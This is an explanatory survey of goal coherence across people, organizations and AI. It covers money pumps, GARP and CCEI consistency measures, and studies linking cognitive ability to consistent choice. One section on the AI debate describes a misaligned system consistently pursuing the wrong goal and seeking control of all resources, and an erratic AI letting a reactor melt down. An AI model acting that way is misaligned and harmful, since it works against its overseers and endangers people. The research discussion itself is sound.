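# Whether more intelligent people and organizations have more coherent goals

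## What does it mean to have coherent goals?

In the study of decisions, coherence is how far an agent's behavior fits one consistent set of goals. An agent is anything that acts to bring about some outcomes and avoid others, including people, companies, government ministries, animals and some computer programs. Economists have long tested people's choices for contradictions. Psychologists study how steadily people hold to their goals, and organizational researchers ask whether an organization of thousands of people can have goals at all. Researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) took up the subject because some arguments about advanced AI assume that an agent's goals become more unified as the agent becomes more capable. People, firms and governments can help test that assumption because they are capable and yet often undermine their own goals.

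"Coherence" has several meanings that are easy to confuse. The most exact one comes from economics and starts with a way to assign numbers to an agent's preferences.

### Utility functions and money pumps

A utility function assigns each outcome a number so that the agent always picks the available option with the highest number. If a woman prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, a function that gives tea a 3, coffee a 2 and juice a 1 predicts which drink she will choose from any menu of the three or fewer. The numbers 30, 7 and 1 would predict her choices equally well, because only their order matters here.

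The size of the numbers starts to matter when outcomes depend on chance. Economists then multiply each outcome's number by its probability, add up the results and call the total expected utility. Suppose the woman must choose between a certain coffee and a coin toss that brings either tea or juice. On the 3-2-1 scale, the toss is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2, the same as the coffee, so she has no reason to prefer either. On the 30-7-1 scale, the toss is worth 15.5 and the coffee 7, so she should choose the toss.

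She doesn't need to have any numbers in her head for this to work. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the likely behavior of powerful AI systems, describes an agent that behaves *as if* it maximized expected utility. The agent does need preferences that form a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives two conditions for that. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two options, if only to call them equally good. Transitivity means that an agent who likes C at least as much as B, and B at least as much as A, also likes C at least as much as A. Philosophers dispute even these modest conditions. For example, someone choosing between a life in music and a life in medicine may be unable to compare the two.

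A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent with intransitive preferences poorer with nothing gained, even though the agent finds each trade acceptable. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives an example set in 1955. A newly hired academic can choose contract A, a full professorship at $5,000; B, an associate professorship at $5,500; or C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the higher rank outweighs a small loss of pay. But the academic prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the difference in rank.

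The academic starts with contract A. The dean hints that C might be available, and the academic slips him $20 for the swap. The academic then pays another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The academic now has the original contract, is $60 poorer, and would still pay to exchange A for C. No utility function can describe these preferences, because it would have to assign A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

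The size of the loss doesn't matter. In Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the same kind of cycle runs through three pizza toppings and costs only one cent, but he still counts it as self-defeating. Such a cycle can also cause losses without a swindler. In Omohundro's example, someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis will drive around in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off.

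Gustafsson accepts that foresight would protect the academic from the simple version of this scheme. An academic who knows that all three offers are coming should take C and stop there, since the next swap leads to A minus a payment, which is worse than C. But a cleverer dean can change the order of the offers. He first asks for $20 to leave contract A alone. If the academic refuses, he will offer to replace A with B, and if the academic refuses that too, he will offer to replace A with C. The academic reasons backward from the last offer, which the academic would accept because C is better than A. Turning down B therefore means ending up with C, and B is better than C, so the academic would accept B. Refusing to pay at the start thus leads to B, and A is better than B even after paying $20. So the academic pays to keep A, despite knowing the whole scheme and being able to keep A for free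 by refusing all three offers.

A harder objection is that whether choices look contradictory depends on how an observer describes the options. The academic may enjoy haggling, which would make "contract A after a good haggle" a different and better outcome than plain A. If outcomes can be redescribed without limit, no behavior counts as contradictory. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same whenever it would be irrational to prefer one to the other. This rule prevents unlimited redescription, but it requires a judgment about what is reasonable to care about, and anyone who calls an agent incoherent makes a similar judgment.

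### Four senses of coherence

Choices have *choice consistency* when a single ranking of the options could explain them all. A money pump exploits choices that lack it. Choice consistency is also the easiest kind of coherence to measure. Economists test whether choices made under different budgets satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), and use the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) to measure how close inconsistent choices come to satisfying it.

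An agent with several goals can still be consistent in this sense. A hospital's managers might care about speed, safety and cost, and trade them off at fixed rates, valuing an hour off a patient's wait at $50 and the prevention of one serious complication at $200,000. They would open a new reception desk that costs $300,000 a year and saves patients 8,000 hours, worth $400,000. They would reject a faster discharge routine that saves 10,000 hours, worth $500,000, but causes three more complications, which count for $600,000. As long as the rates stay fixed, a utility function describes every decision. But the hospital lacks *goal unity*, which means having one overriding objective, or a few that are firmly ranked, instead of many loosely connected ones.

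Conversely, someone with a single goal can make inconsistent choices. A miser may care only about money all their life, yet cross town to save $10 on a $20 shirt and refuse the same trip to save $10 on a $500 coat. These choices are inconsistent because the trip and the savings are the same in both cases.

A person who drops every plan after a month lacks *goal stability*, which means keeping the same goals over time and across situations. Suppose someone studies Portuguese in March, trains for a marathon in April and works on a novel in May. On any one day in April, this person may choose quite consistently, preferring running shoes to dictionaries and sleep to parties. The dean's trick would not reveal the problem, because the argument holds the agent's preferences constant from the first offer to the last. The damage shows only over the year, in which the person pays for three courses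 and finishes none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the general pattern, in which a series of choices can serve a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems well suited to them.

Psychologists measure something close to goal stability by asking people about themselves. The Brief Grit Scale includes a group of items on "consistency of interests", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *True Grit*. People score lower if they say they often set a goal but later choose to pursue a different one. Yet a person can have a good reason to change goals, such as a medical student who switches to law after discovering a horror of blood.

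*Internal coordination* is the degree to which an agent's parts, or its actions at different times, help each other instead of undoing each other's work. Suppose the hospital's surgeons spend $900,000 on equipment that will prevent one serious complication, while the emergency department turns down a $60,000 change that would also have prevented one. Each department may have its own rate for trading money against safety and apply it consistently. But if the hospital had reversed both decisions, it would have prevented just as many complications and spent $840,000 less. Omohundro remarks that irrationality in a whole system often comes from conflict between parts that are each locally rational.

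Coordination can also fail within one person. Someone who joins a gym every January and cancels every March may want to be fit all year round, for decades. Their goal is then stable, but their decisions in January and March keep undoing each other.

A thermostat seems more coherent than any of these agents only because it can do so little. It reads one temperature and switches one heater. If somebody leaves a window open, the thermostat runs the heater all night while the heat escapes. If somebody puts a candle under the sensor, the heater stays off while the room gets cold. "It keeps the room at 20 degrees" describes the device well in the conditions its makers planned for, but poorly in others. A person in the same room could shut the window, put on a sweater, or decide that fresh air matters more than warmth. Those options give the person many more ways to stay warm, but also many more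 ways to look inconsistent.

### Intelligence, capability and good goals

"Intelligence" also needs a definition. In people, *cognitive ability* means what intelligence tests measure. In one such test, Raven's matrices, the test-taker picks the missing piece of a grid of patterns. An organization cannot take such a test. For organizations and machines, the more useful term is *capability*, meaning how much an agent can get done. A company of ordinary people with good routines may have more of it than a company of brilliant people. AI researchers judge capability by scores on sets of test problems or, failing that, by the size of a model, which *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) calls an imperfect proxy for intelligence.

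The difference between cognitive ability and capability affects what a correlation with coherence can show. Puzzle tests do not measure how coherent a person's life is, so a link between cognitive ability and coherence would be a real finding about people. But an organization whose departments undo each other's work gets less done, so any measure of what it gets done partly reflects its internal coordination. Some positive relation between capability and coherence therefore follows from how capability is defined.

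Coherent goals need not be good ones. An embezzler who works patiently for ten years to empty a pension fund may pass every test of consistency, unity and stability. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), which proposes testing AI systems with the economists' axioms, notes that a system that satisfies all the axioms acts on some well-defined set of beliefs and some utility function, but that both "could be terrible". The axioms establish that some objective would explain the system's choices, but they don't limit what that objective is, and a finite set of choices will usually fit many.

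### The dispute

One side expects capable agents to become more consistent, because contradictions waste resources. Omohundro argues that competitors in a market, like competing species in nature, find and exploit an agent's irrationalities, which pushes the agent toward consistency. An AI system able to rewrite its own software could even remove weaknesses before anyone exploited them, if fixing them did not take too many resources. It would also have reason to keep its goals fixed, since a later version with different goals would no longer serve the present ones.

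The other side observes that the most capable agents we know are inconsistent. People sabotage their own plans and change their aims, and large institutions are not obviously better. In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein turned this observation into the hot mess theory, the hypothesis that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Hägele and colleagues describe a survey that supported it, in which people ranked animals, humans, organizations and AI models on intelligence and coherence.

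Some of the disagreement is about what "coherence" means. *From drift to hot mess*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, says people argued past each other because they used the word in several different senses. Omohundro's argument is about consistent choices and stable goals. The everyday view of people and institutions as a mess is based at least as much on their lack of a unified goal and their poor internal coordination. A growing firm could add goals every year while making its choices more consistent, so both sides could cite it as evidence.

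For AI, the answer affects what kind of failure to prepare for. Researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues a goal other than the one its makers intended. The most worrying kind of misaligned system acts as a utility maximizer, always doing whatever scores highest on its own utility function. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which examines the argument that AI could cause a human catastrophe, notes that for many utility functions such an agent has reason to control anything that helps it influence the outcome, potentially all resources. Such a misaligned system would pursue the wrong goal consistently and competently.

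An erratic system fails in a different way. Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI system that sets out to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry, and lets the reactor melt down. They compare such failures to industrial accidents. To tell the two kinds of failure apart in existing models, they ask a model the same question at least 30 times. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, the error is all bias, meaning systematic deviation. If its wrong answers differ, much of the error is variance. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which ranges from 0 to 1.

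Erratic and steady errors also have different remedies. Combining the answers from many attempts cancels out much of the scatter, and Hägele and colleagues find that it makes errors less erratic. It doesn't reduce a steady error, because every attempt contains the same one. An operator can average thirty answers to an exam question, but this method is of limited use when an action cannot be undone, as in running a reactor.

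## How is consistency of choice measured, and how good are the measures?

Economists can test people's choices for consistency without asking them what they want. They record what a person buys with different budgets at different prices, and look for purchases that contradict each other. The method relies on revealed preference, the idea that a person who buys one basket of goods likes it at least as much as any other basket they could have bought with the same money.

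### From shopping baskets to a utility function

Suppose apples cost $1 and pears cost $2, and a shopper spends $10 on two apples and four pears. Four apples and two pears would have cost only $8, leaving $2 for more fruit, so the shopper has revealed a strict preference for the basket with more pears. A week later apples cost $2 and pears cost $1, and the shopper spends $10 on four apples and two pears. The basket with more pears would now have cost only $8, so the shopper has revealed the opposite preference. No utility function can explain both purchases, because it would have to give each basket a higher number than the other.

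Contradictions can also involve longer chains of choices, as with the academic's three contracts, and GARP covers those too. Basket A is revealed preferred to basket B if the shopper bought A when B cost no more, or if a series of such purchases leads from A to B. GARP then requires that the shopper never buy B when A is cheaper.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when it can be explained by a utility function that has no sudden jumps and rises whenever the shopper gets more of any good. One direction is easy to prove, since anyone who maximizes such a function never violates GARP. For the other direction, Afriat showed how to build such a function from the purchases.

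If the shopper had instead bought four apples and three pears in the first week, and three apples and four pears in the second, the purchases wouldn't conflict, because each basket cost $10 and the other would have cost $11 that week. Both choices can be explained by a utility function that gives any basket the lower of its costs at the two weeks' prices. Both purchased baskets get a 10. Any other basket the shopper could have afforded in a given week cost $10 or less at that week's prices, so its utility is no higher than that of the basket bought. Afriat's general construction is similar, but it also uses a weight and a starting value for each purchase.

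### Scoring imperfect choices

Most people violate GARP if they make enough choices, so economists need to measure how badly they fail. The usual measure is the CCEI, which Afriat proposed in the early 1970s. It counts a rejected basket as worse only if it was cheaper than the purchased one by some margin, and finds the smallest margin that removes every contradiction. In the original fruit example, the shopper spent $10 each time and the rejected basket cost $8. If we count only baskets that cost less than 80% of what the shopper spent, neither basket counts as worse than the other and the contradiction disappears. At 81% the contradiction would remain, so the CCEI is 0.8.

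The *money pump index* measures how much money a trader could extract from the shopper. Suppose the two price lists alternate each week. When apples are cheap, the trader buys four apples and two pears for $8. When pears are cheap, he buys two apples and four pears for $8. Each week, he sells the shopper the basket the shopper wants at that week's shop prices. Over two weeks, the shopper pays $20 for fruit that cost the trader $16, so the trader gains $4, or 20% of the shopper's spending. When the data contain many contradictions, researchers usually average the gain over them.

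The *Houtman-Maks index* is the largest share of choices that contains no contradiction. In the fruit example, it is one out of two. Economists also use Varian's index, which allows a different margin for each purchase, and the minimum cost index, which is based on the cheapest set of comparisons one could ignore to remove all contradictions.

The CCEI remains the standard measure. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), an experimental study of choice under uncertainty, gives the usual reasons for choosing it, including that it has a natural economic interpretation and that researchers can compute it for several kinds of utility function. But in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Echenique (2021) objects to describing a score of 0.8 as wasting 20% of one's income, as many studies do. The objection is that waste means reaching the same level of well-being at a higher cost than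 necessary, and if no utility function fits the person's choices, it is unclear what that level of well-being could be.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend a more careful reading, which Echenique accepts. On this reading, the shopper has a stable utility function but sometimes overpays for the utility they get. A CCEI of 0.8 means that under some utility function the shopper never overspent by more than 20%, and that under any other they overspent by about that much or more at least once. The score is therefore a limit on overspending in the worst purchase and can be a poor guide to the typical one.

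Echenique illustrates the consequences with two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each have two conflicting sets of tastes and go shopping ten times. Alice follows one set on nine trips, while Bob switches every time. Both get a CCEI of 0.8. The Houtman-Maks index separates them, because removing one of Alice's choices leaves the rest consistent, while five of Bob's would have to be removed. In another of his examples, two purchases also give a CCEI of 0.8, but a trader could extract 35% of the money spent, compared with 20% in the fruit example.

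In real data the indices agree more closely than these examples suggest. *Rationality and Cooperation* (Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos, 2026) sorted 196 participants into quarters by CCEI and again by Varian's index. More than 94% were in the same quarter both times.

### The two-account task

Grocery purchases are a messy way to test consistency, so most recent studies use an experiment. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014), 1,182 members of a Dutch survey panel divided points between a blue and a red account 25 times. Each time, the computer drew a new line on a graph, and the participant chose a split by picking a spot on it. One line in the instructions offered, among other options, 20 blue points and 41 red, or 55.4 blue and 17.6 red, so each extra red point meant giving up about 1.5 blue ones. The computer then picked one of the two accounts with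 equal chances, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, it picked one of the 25 rounds, and the participant received a euro for every four points earned in that round.

A cautious person might split the points evenly to avoid a bad result, while a gambler might put everything into whichever account is cheaper. Both can be perfectly consistent, so the test doesn't favor either attitude to risk. The participants' average CCEI was 0.881, and 22.8% had no violations.

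Whether 0.881 is good depends on what an inconsistent person would have scored. Some sets of budgets cannot reveal inconsistency. For example, if each month's budget could buy everything that the previous month's could and more, no pattern of purchases would violate GARP. Choi and colleagues therefore simulated 25,000 participants who picked points at random. All of them violated GARP, and their average score was 0.659. Only about 5% of the simulated participants scored above 0.925, compared with more than half of the real ones. No score is a natural cutoff for "consistent enough", but the economist Hal Varian suggested 0.95, which 45% of the real participants exceeded.

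### Consistent but careless

A participant who puts every point into the blue account in all 25 rounds gets a perfect CCEI of 1. The choices never conflict, because a utility function that counts only blue points explains all of them. But this person is ignoring prices. Suppose the budget line in one round runs from 50 blue points to 100 red ones. Choosing all blue gives an even chance of 50 points or nothing, while choosing all red gives an even chance of 100 points or nothing, which is better whatever the person's attitude to risk.

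Economists say that the red option *first-order stochastically dominates* the blue one, meaning that for any amount of money, red gives at least as high a chance of winning more than that amount, and for some amounts a higher chance. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), a survey of the field, treats this as the natural way to rank risky options, much as "more is better" is for goods.

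A stricter test called fGARP adds this requirement. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues, who use it, explain that it applies GARP to a participant's real choices together with their mirror images. Because the accounts have equal chances, someone who cares only about money should be indifferent between 50 points in blue and 50 points in red. So if a participant chose 50 blue points on a line running from 50 blue to 100 red, the researchers add an imaginary choice of 50 red points on a line running from 100 blue to 50 red. The participant passed over 50 red points at half the price in the real choice and 50 blue points at half the price in the mirror image. The two choices therefore contradict each other, and the score for this pair falls from 1 to 0.5.

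People with perfect scores are often careless in this way too. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, reanalyzed three large studies that used the two-account task. People put more into the more expensive account in 24% to 34% of their choices, depending on the study, and those with a CCEI of exactly 1 did so in 22% to 36%. A perfect score on the ordinary test therefore gives almost no information about whether someone avoids this mistake.

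The stricter test, like Gustafsson's rule about redescribed outcomes, needs a judgment about what is reasonable to care about, in this case money and odds but not colors. Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) argues that every test of consistency needs some such standard from outside the choices themselves. For the mirror images, the outside assumption is easy to see and hard to dispute. A similar assumption about supermarket purchases would be much more doubtful, because a shopper may well have a reason to prefer pears.

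Even a perfect fGARP score is no evidence of goal unity, because someone with many goals, like the hospital's managers, can achieve one by trading them off at fixed rates. It is also no evidence of goal stability, because the experiment takes only one sitting.

Passing a GARP test also does not show that a person spends money sensibly over time. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (Crawford and Pless, 2026) adapts an example in which a household buys two units each of two goods in a week when every unit costs $2, and one of each in a week when every unit costs $1. The household would have spent $8 instead of $10 if it had bought the larger amount in the cheaper week. The purchases still satisfy GARP, because the household may have wanted more in the expensive week, for instance for a Thanksgiving feast.

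### Does the same person get the same score twice?

Researchers often treat the CCEI as a personal trait and look for its links with education, wealth or cognitive ability. That makes sense only if people who score high once tend to score high again. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues checked this in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements* (2022), using eight datasets covering more than 1,600 people. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. By the convention they followed, a value below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, and 0.75 or above is good or better.

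In the main experiment, 148 people recruited online made 40 hypothetical decisions about sharing money with their best friend, at varying exchange rates, and then repeated the task. They did this with three displays (a line on a graph, a slider and a list of options). The reliability of the CCEI was 0.52 for the graph, 0.50 for the list and 0.43 for the slider. Agreement between displays was lower, at about 0.4. In five published datasets, including that of Choi and colleagues, the CCEI's reliability ranged from 0.18 to 0.50. The Houtman-Maks index was no more reliable overall, and neither index reached the "good" range in any dataset.

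Five months later, 97 of the 148 participants took the graph version again. Reliability over that period was 0.51, almost the same as within a single session. So whatever differences between people the test does pick up seem to last for months.

Low reliability can mean that a test is noisy, or that people hardly differ in what it measures. Nitsch and colleagues tentatively favor the second explanation. When they let participants revise some of their earlier choices, which should have removed slips of the mouse, neither consistency nor reliability improved. Most people were also highly consistent to begin with, which leaves little room for differences. The group average predicted a person's next score roughly twice as accurately as the person's own earlier score did.

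This helps economists who want to model people in general as utility maximizers, but it makes individuals hard to rank. It also weakens the measured correlation between consistency and other traits. If consistency and another trait truly correlate at 0.4, researchers using a consistency test with a reliability of 0.5 will find a correlation of about 0.28, even if they measure the other trait perfectly. Averages over large groups are much less affected, because the noise in individual scores mostly cancels out.

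### From the experiment to the supermarket

A more demanding check is whether people who choose consistently in an experiment also do so when they shop. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, worked with a chain of more than 400 supermarkets in southern China. From its records they identified 6,144 customers who had bought both meat and vegetables in every month of 2019 and 2020. They treated each month's purchases as one choice between the two, giving 24 choices per person. Then they recruited 1,055 of these customers for a version of the two-account task, with 22 rounds and 11 options in each.

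Average consistency scores were almost identical, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but the two scores were uncorrelated across customers. The money pump, Houtman-Maks and minimum cost indices gave the same result.

Risky investments and groceries may be too different. To test this, Chen and colleagues recruited another 302 customers for three tasks of 22 rounds each. Participants completed the two-account task, divided tokens between themselves and a stranger, and divided 50 yuan between ham and tomatoes. Chen and colleagues also compared supermarket scores across types of food for 822 customers and across years for 938.

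| Scores that Chen and colleagues compared | People | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two-account task and supermarket | 1,055 | near zero |
| Two-account task and sharing task | 302 | 0.41 |
| Two-account task and food task | 302 | 0.31 |
| Sharing task and food task | 302 | 0.25 |
| Supermarket, different types of food | 822 | −0.05 to 0.17 |
| Supermarket, different years | 938 | 0.11 to 0.19 |

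Consistency scores from the two on-screen tasks, choosing between ham and tomatoes and dividing money, were thus more closely related than scores from two sets of real grocery purchases. The setting seems to matter more than the type of goods. But most of the 302 people in the follow-up didn't shop often enough for a reliable supermarket score, so nobody knows whether consistency in the ham-and-tomato task predicts consistency in supermarket purchases.

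Supermarket scores from different years correlate at only about 0.15, which also limits how strongly they can correlate with anything else. If the supermarket score has a reliability of 0.15 and the experimental score 0.5, the expected correlation between them would be only about 0.27 even if both measured exactly the same trait. A correlation of that size would be easy to detect in a sample of 1,055 people, so the two scores clearly don't measure the same thing. But a weak true correlation of, say, 0.2 would appear as roughly 0.05 and could easily be missed.

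Supermarket data are part of the trouble because they are a poor record of the budgets and prices shoppers faced. Chen and colleagues had to reconstruct each budget from what the person bought, and they used shelf prices even when customers paid a discounted price. They calculated the "price of meat" as the average price per kilogram of the meat each customer chose, so a switch from cheap cuts to expensive ones looks like a price rise. Looking only at pork and leafy vegetables reduces this problem without removing it, and the correlations barely changed when they did so. When they assumed more about shoppers' preferences, for example that people buy more of both foods as their budgets grow, the correlations within the supermarket data rose substantially, but the correlation between supermarket and experiment stayed near zero.

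A high supermarket score can also arise almost by chance. Chen and colleagues kept each customer's monthly budgets but shuffled the shares spent on meat and vegetables among the months. Someone who always spends about 60% on meat will score well under any shuffle. Chen and colleagues therefore classified a person as an approximate utility maximizer only if fewer than 5% of the shuffled versions scored higher than the real one. In the experiment, 77% of people met this standard, but in the supermarket only 23% did, despite the average score of 0.946.

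Scores also depend on the level of detail in the data. Crawford and Pless analyzed, day by day and item by item, the purchases of 1,664 Danish households that scanned the barcode of everything they bought. The average score was 0.51. Earlier studies that combined purchases into monthly totals for broad groups of products reported 0.97 and 0.99. Crawford and Pless argue that monthly totals hide real inefficiency, and conclude that households waste almost half of their day-to-day budgets. But a household buys only a few of its usual products on any given day, so 98% of the prices needed for the analysis were missing. Crawford and Pless filled the gaps with random draws from the prices recorded for the same item on other days, which may account for some of the apparent waste. We can't tell which group of people is more consistent by comparing a score of 0.95 from one study with a score of 0.5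 from another.

The predictors of consistency differed between Chen and colleagues' two settings. In the experiment, people scored higher in the second half of the rounds than in the first (0.981 against 0.967), apparently because they were learning the task. More neurotic people scored slightly lower. Cognitive ability, measured with seven Raven's matrices, predicted how well people avoided dominated options but not their ordinary CCEI.

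About a quarter of participants in the follow-up used a rule of thumb, choosing options near the middle whenever the two prices were similar. Of those who did so in the two-account task, 45% also did so in the sharing task, compared with 20% of the others. Some of the correlation between tasks may therefore come from a habit of using the same kind of screen in the same way.

How often people shopped was the best predictor of their CCEI in the supermarket. Ten more shopping days a month went with a CCEI about 0.024 higher there, but shopping frequency had no clear association with CCEI in the experiment. Practice may explain the supermarket result, though monthly averages based on more trips are probably also steadier. All the personal characteristics together explained 2% of the variation in CCEI in the experiment. In the supermarket, those characteristics and a control for how demanding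 each customer's budgets were explained 8%. In a later version of the paper, Chen and colleagues add that the two scores predict different consumer behaviors. They suggest that choice consistency is a set of skills and not a single ability.

The supermarket records also allow a rough test of goal stability. If a customer is consistent within spring and within fall but less so across the two, the customer's tastes have probably changed. Combining spring and fall lowered the average score by 0.012, compared with 0.009 when the researchers split the same months at random. Customers shifted toward vegetables in spring, when most vegetables are freshest. They also chose differently at mealtimes than at other hours, and when buying discounted goods. All of these changes count as inconsistency under GARP, even when they are sensible.

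## Do people with higher cognitive ability make more consistent economic choices?

On average they do, but the link is weak. *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment* (Burks, Carpenter and colleagues, 2009) reports a study of 1,066 trainee drivers at a large American trucking company. The trainees took Raven's matrices and then made choices for real money. In one set of choices, they repeatedly chose between the same lottery and a sure payment that grew each time. Someone who preferred the lottery to $3 but took a sure $4 should also take a sure $5, so Burks and colleagues counted trainees as inconsistent if they went back to the lottery. Another set offered smaller payments soon or larger ones later, and allowed the same kind of check.

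Trainees in the top quarter of IQ scores were about 25% more likely than those in the bottom quarter to make consistent choices about risk, and about 15% more likely to make consistent choices about time. The gaps remained after Burks and colleagues adjusted for schooling, age, race, gender, household income and eleven personality traits.

### How strong is the link?

Choi and colleagues put the correlation among the truckers at roughly 0.22. In their own Dutch data, 467 participants had also answered the three trick questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, and those who got more of them right tended to have a higher CCEI, with a correlation of 0.19. One question asks for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents, though 10 cents is the answer that first comes to mind.

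Drichoutis and Nayga (2017), in *Economic rationality under cognitive load*, gave 178 students in Athens nine Raven's matrices and 60 rounds of the two-account task. For each additional matrix a student solved, their CCEI was about 0.01 higher on average, and their largest contradiction-free set included almost one more of the 60 choices. These differences correspond to correlations of about 0.17 and 0.2. The number of matrices solved had no clear link with the money pump or minimum cost indices.

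Some studies find no clear link with the CCEI, including Chen and colleagues' experiment with supermarket customers. In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001) had mathematics scores for 37 sixth graders who took part in an experiment with snacks. Pupils with better scores had slightly fewer GARP violations, but the estimate is very rough. The data are consistent with anything from about 1.4 fewer violations to 0.7 more for each standard deviation (11 points) of increase in the score. With so few pupils, the study would usually fail to detect a true correlation of 0.2.

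| Study | People | Test of ability | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burks and colleagues | 1,066 trainee truckers | Raven's matrices | about 0.22 |
| Choi and colleagues | 467 Dutch adults | three trick questions | 0.19 |
| Drichoutis and Nayga | 178 Greek students | nine Raven's matrices | about 0.17 to 0.2, on two of the indices |
| Chen and colleagues | 1,055 Chinese shoppers | seven Raven's matrices | none clear for the CCEI |
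| Harbaugh and colleagues | 37 sixth graders | school mathematics test | about 0.12, could be chance |

Suppose ability and consistency scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.2. If we picked two people at random, the one with the higher ability score would be the more consistent about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated.

The true link is probably stronger than the measured one, because the CCEI is a noisy measure of an individual's consistency. Nitsch and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.18 to 0.50. With those reliabilities, the Dutch correlation of 0.19 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.27 to 0.45, even if the trick questions measured ability perfectly. The more able of two people would then be the more consistent 59% to 65% of the time.

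The correlation of 0.19 also looks less weak when compared with a result from a different experiment on risk, which 624 of the Dutch participants had taken part in. Other researchers had used their choices there to estimate how often each person chose at random. Consistency in that experiment correlated with the CCEI at only 0.18, so the three trick questions predicted a person's CCEI about as well.

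### Easy and difficult choices

Burks and colleagues attribute the link between cognitive ability and consistent choices to noise in people's judgments. In their theory, people perceive an option's value with some error, which grows with the option's complexity, and grows faster for people with lower cognitive ability. For example, a lottery that pays $10 on average is harder to value than $10 today, which almost anyone can judge, and people who misjudge the lottery differently each time will choose inconsistently.

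If this is right, ability should matter most when the options are complicated. The truckers' results fit, since IQ made more difference to their choices about lotteries than to their choices about payment dates. The results of the snack experiment, a very simple test, also fit. Harbaugh and colleagues asked 31 second graders, 42 sixth graders and 55 undergraduates to circle the combination of potato chips and juice they liked best on each of 11 pages, then gave them their choice from one of the pages. The second graders, who were about seven, had 4.3 violations on average. The sixth graders, who were about 11, had 2.1 and the undergraduates had 2.0, while random choices would have produced more than eight. Reasoning ability keeps growing after age 11, but that growth seems to have made no further difference on this task.

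The way choices are presented also affects consistency. *Holt-Laury as a gumball machine* describes an experiment with teenagers that replaced a standard list of lotteries with a display based on a gumball machine. Nearly 80% of them chose consistently, a far higher share than among 715 teenagers who had used the list. Teenagers with higher cognitive ability were still more likely to be consistent, but much of the apparent inconsistency on the standard list must come from trouble understanding it.

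Able people can also get a perfect score by knowing how the test works. Harbaugh and colleagues first tried economics professors and graduate students as their adult comparison group. Most chose as much as possible of one snack and none of the other, and later explained that they knew this would satisfy GARP. They cared more about avoiding an embarrassing contradiction than about getting the snacks they wanted. The researchers instead recruited undergraduates who had not yet studied the theory.

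### Wealth and work

More educated, higher-income and younger people also choose more consistently, though the differences are modest. Choi and colleagues found that the average CCEI was about 0.026 lower for less educated participants, 0.033 lower for those with low incomes, and 0.051 lower for older participants. The standard deviation was about 0.14, so the education gap was less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

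The link with wealth is more striking. Choi and colleagues studied the person in each household who handled its finances. When that person's CCEI was one standard deviation higher, the household had 15% to 19% more wealth than others with similar income, education and occupation. The estimate barely changed when the researchers also controlled for earlier income, attitudes to risk and conscientiousness.

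Cognitive ability might explain the link between CCEI and wealth. When Choi and colleagues controlled for scores on the trick questions, the link weakened somewhat but did not disappear. Each additional correct answer was associated with about 12% more wealth, though this could be due to chance. The test is a weak control because it has only three questions and the researchers had to assign the average score to everyone who hadn't taken it. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Consistent people may manage money better, but practice managing money may also make people more consistent.

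Burks and colleagues tracked how long their trainee truckers stayed in the job. Most trainees had borrowed the cost of their training from the company, which forgave the debt after a year of service, but more than half left before then. Trainees with higher IQ scores stayed longer. Scores on a puzzle that tested planning also predicted who would stay, and the effect of IQ shrank when the researchers accounted for those scores. Leaving early doesn't make someone inconsistent, because drivers who find they hate spending weeks away from home may be right to quit. Burks and colleagues suggest that more able trainees were better at foreseeing whether they would like the work.

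### Does ability cause consistency?

People who do well on Raven's matrices may also have had better schooling or take more care over any task a researcher gives them. Researchers can isolate the effect of ability by reducing it for a few minutes and seeing whether people's choices become less consistent.

Drichoutis and Nayga did this by occupying their students' memory. Before each choice, about half of the students saw an eight-digit number for four seconds, which they had to recall after the choice for a chance to win €9. The others had only one digit to remember. The longer number impaired reasoning. Students given it solved 39% of multiplication problems, compared with 56% in the other group, and 86% of addition problems, compared with 92%.

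But the memory load didn't make their choices less consistent. Their average CCEI was 0.94, against 0.93 in the group with one digit, and they were no worse at avoiding dominated options. Allowing for chance, the load could have lowered the CCEI by about 0.015 at most, roughly the difference between two students one standard deviation apart on Raven's matrices.

The two-account task may need little working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Students with eight digits to remember recalled them all 37% of the time after dividing points between the accounts, 34% after clicking a button, and 9% after a multiplication problem. By this measure, dividing the points took no more working memory than clicking a button.

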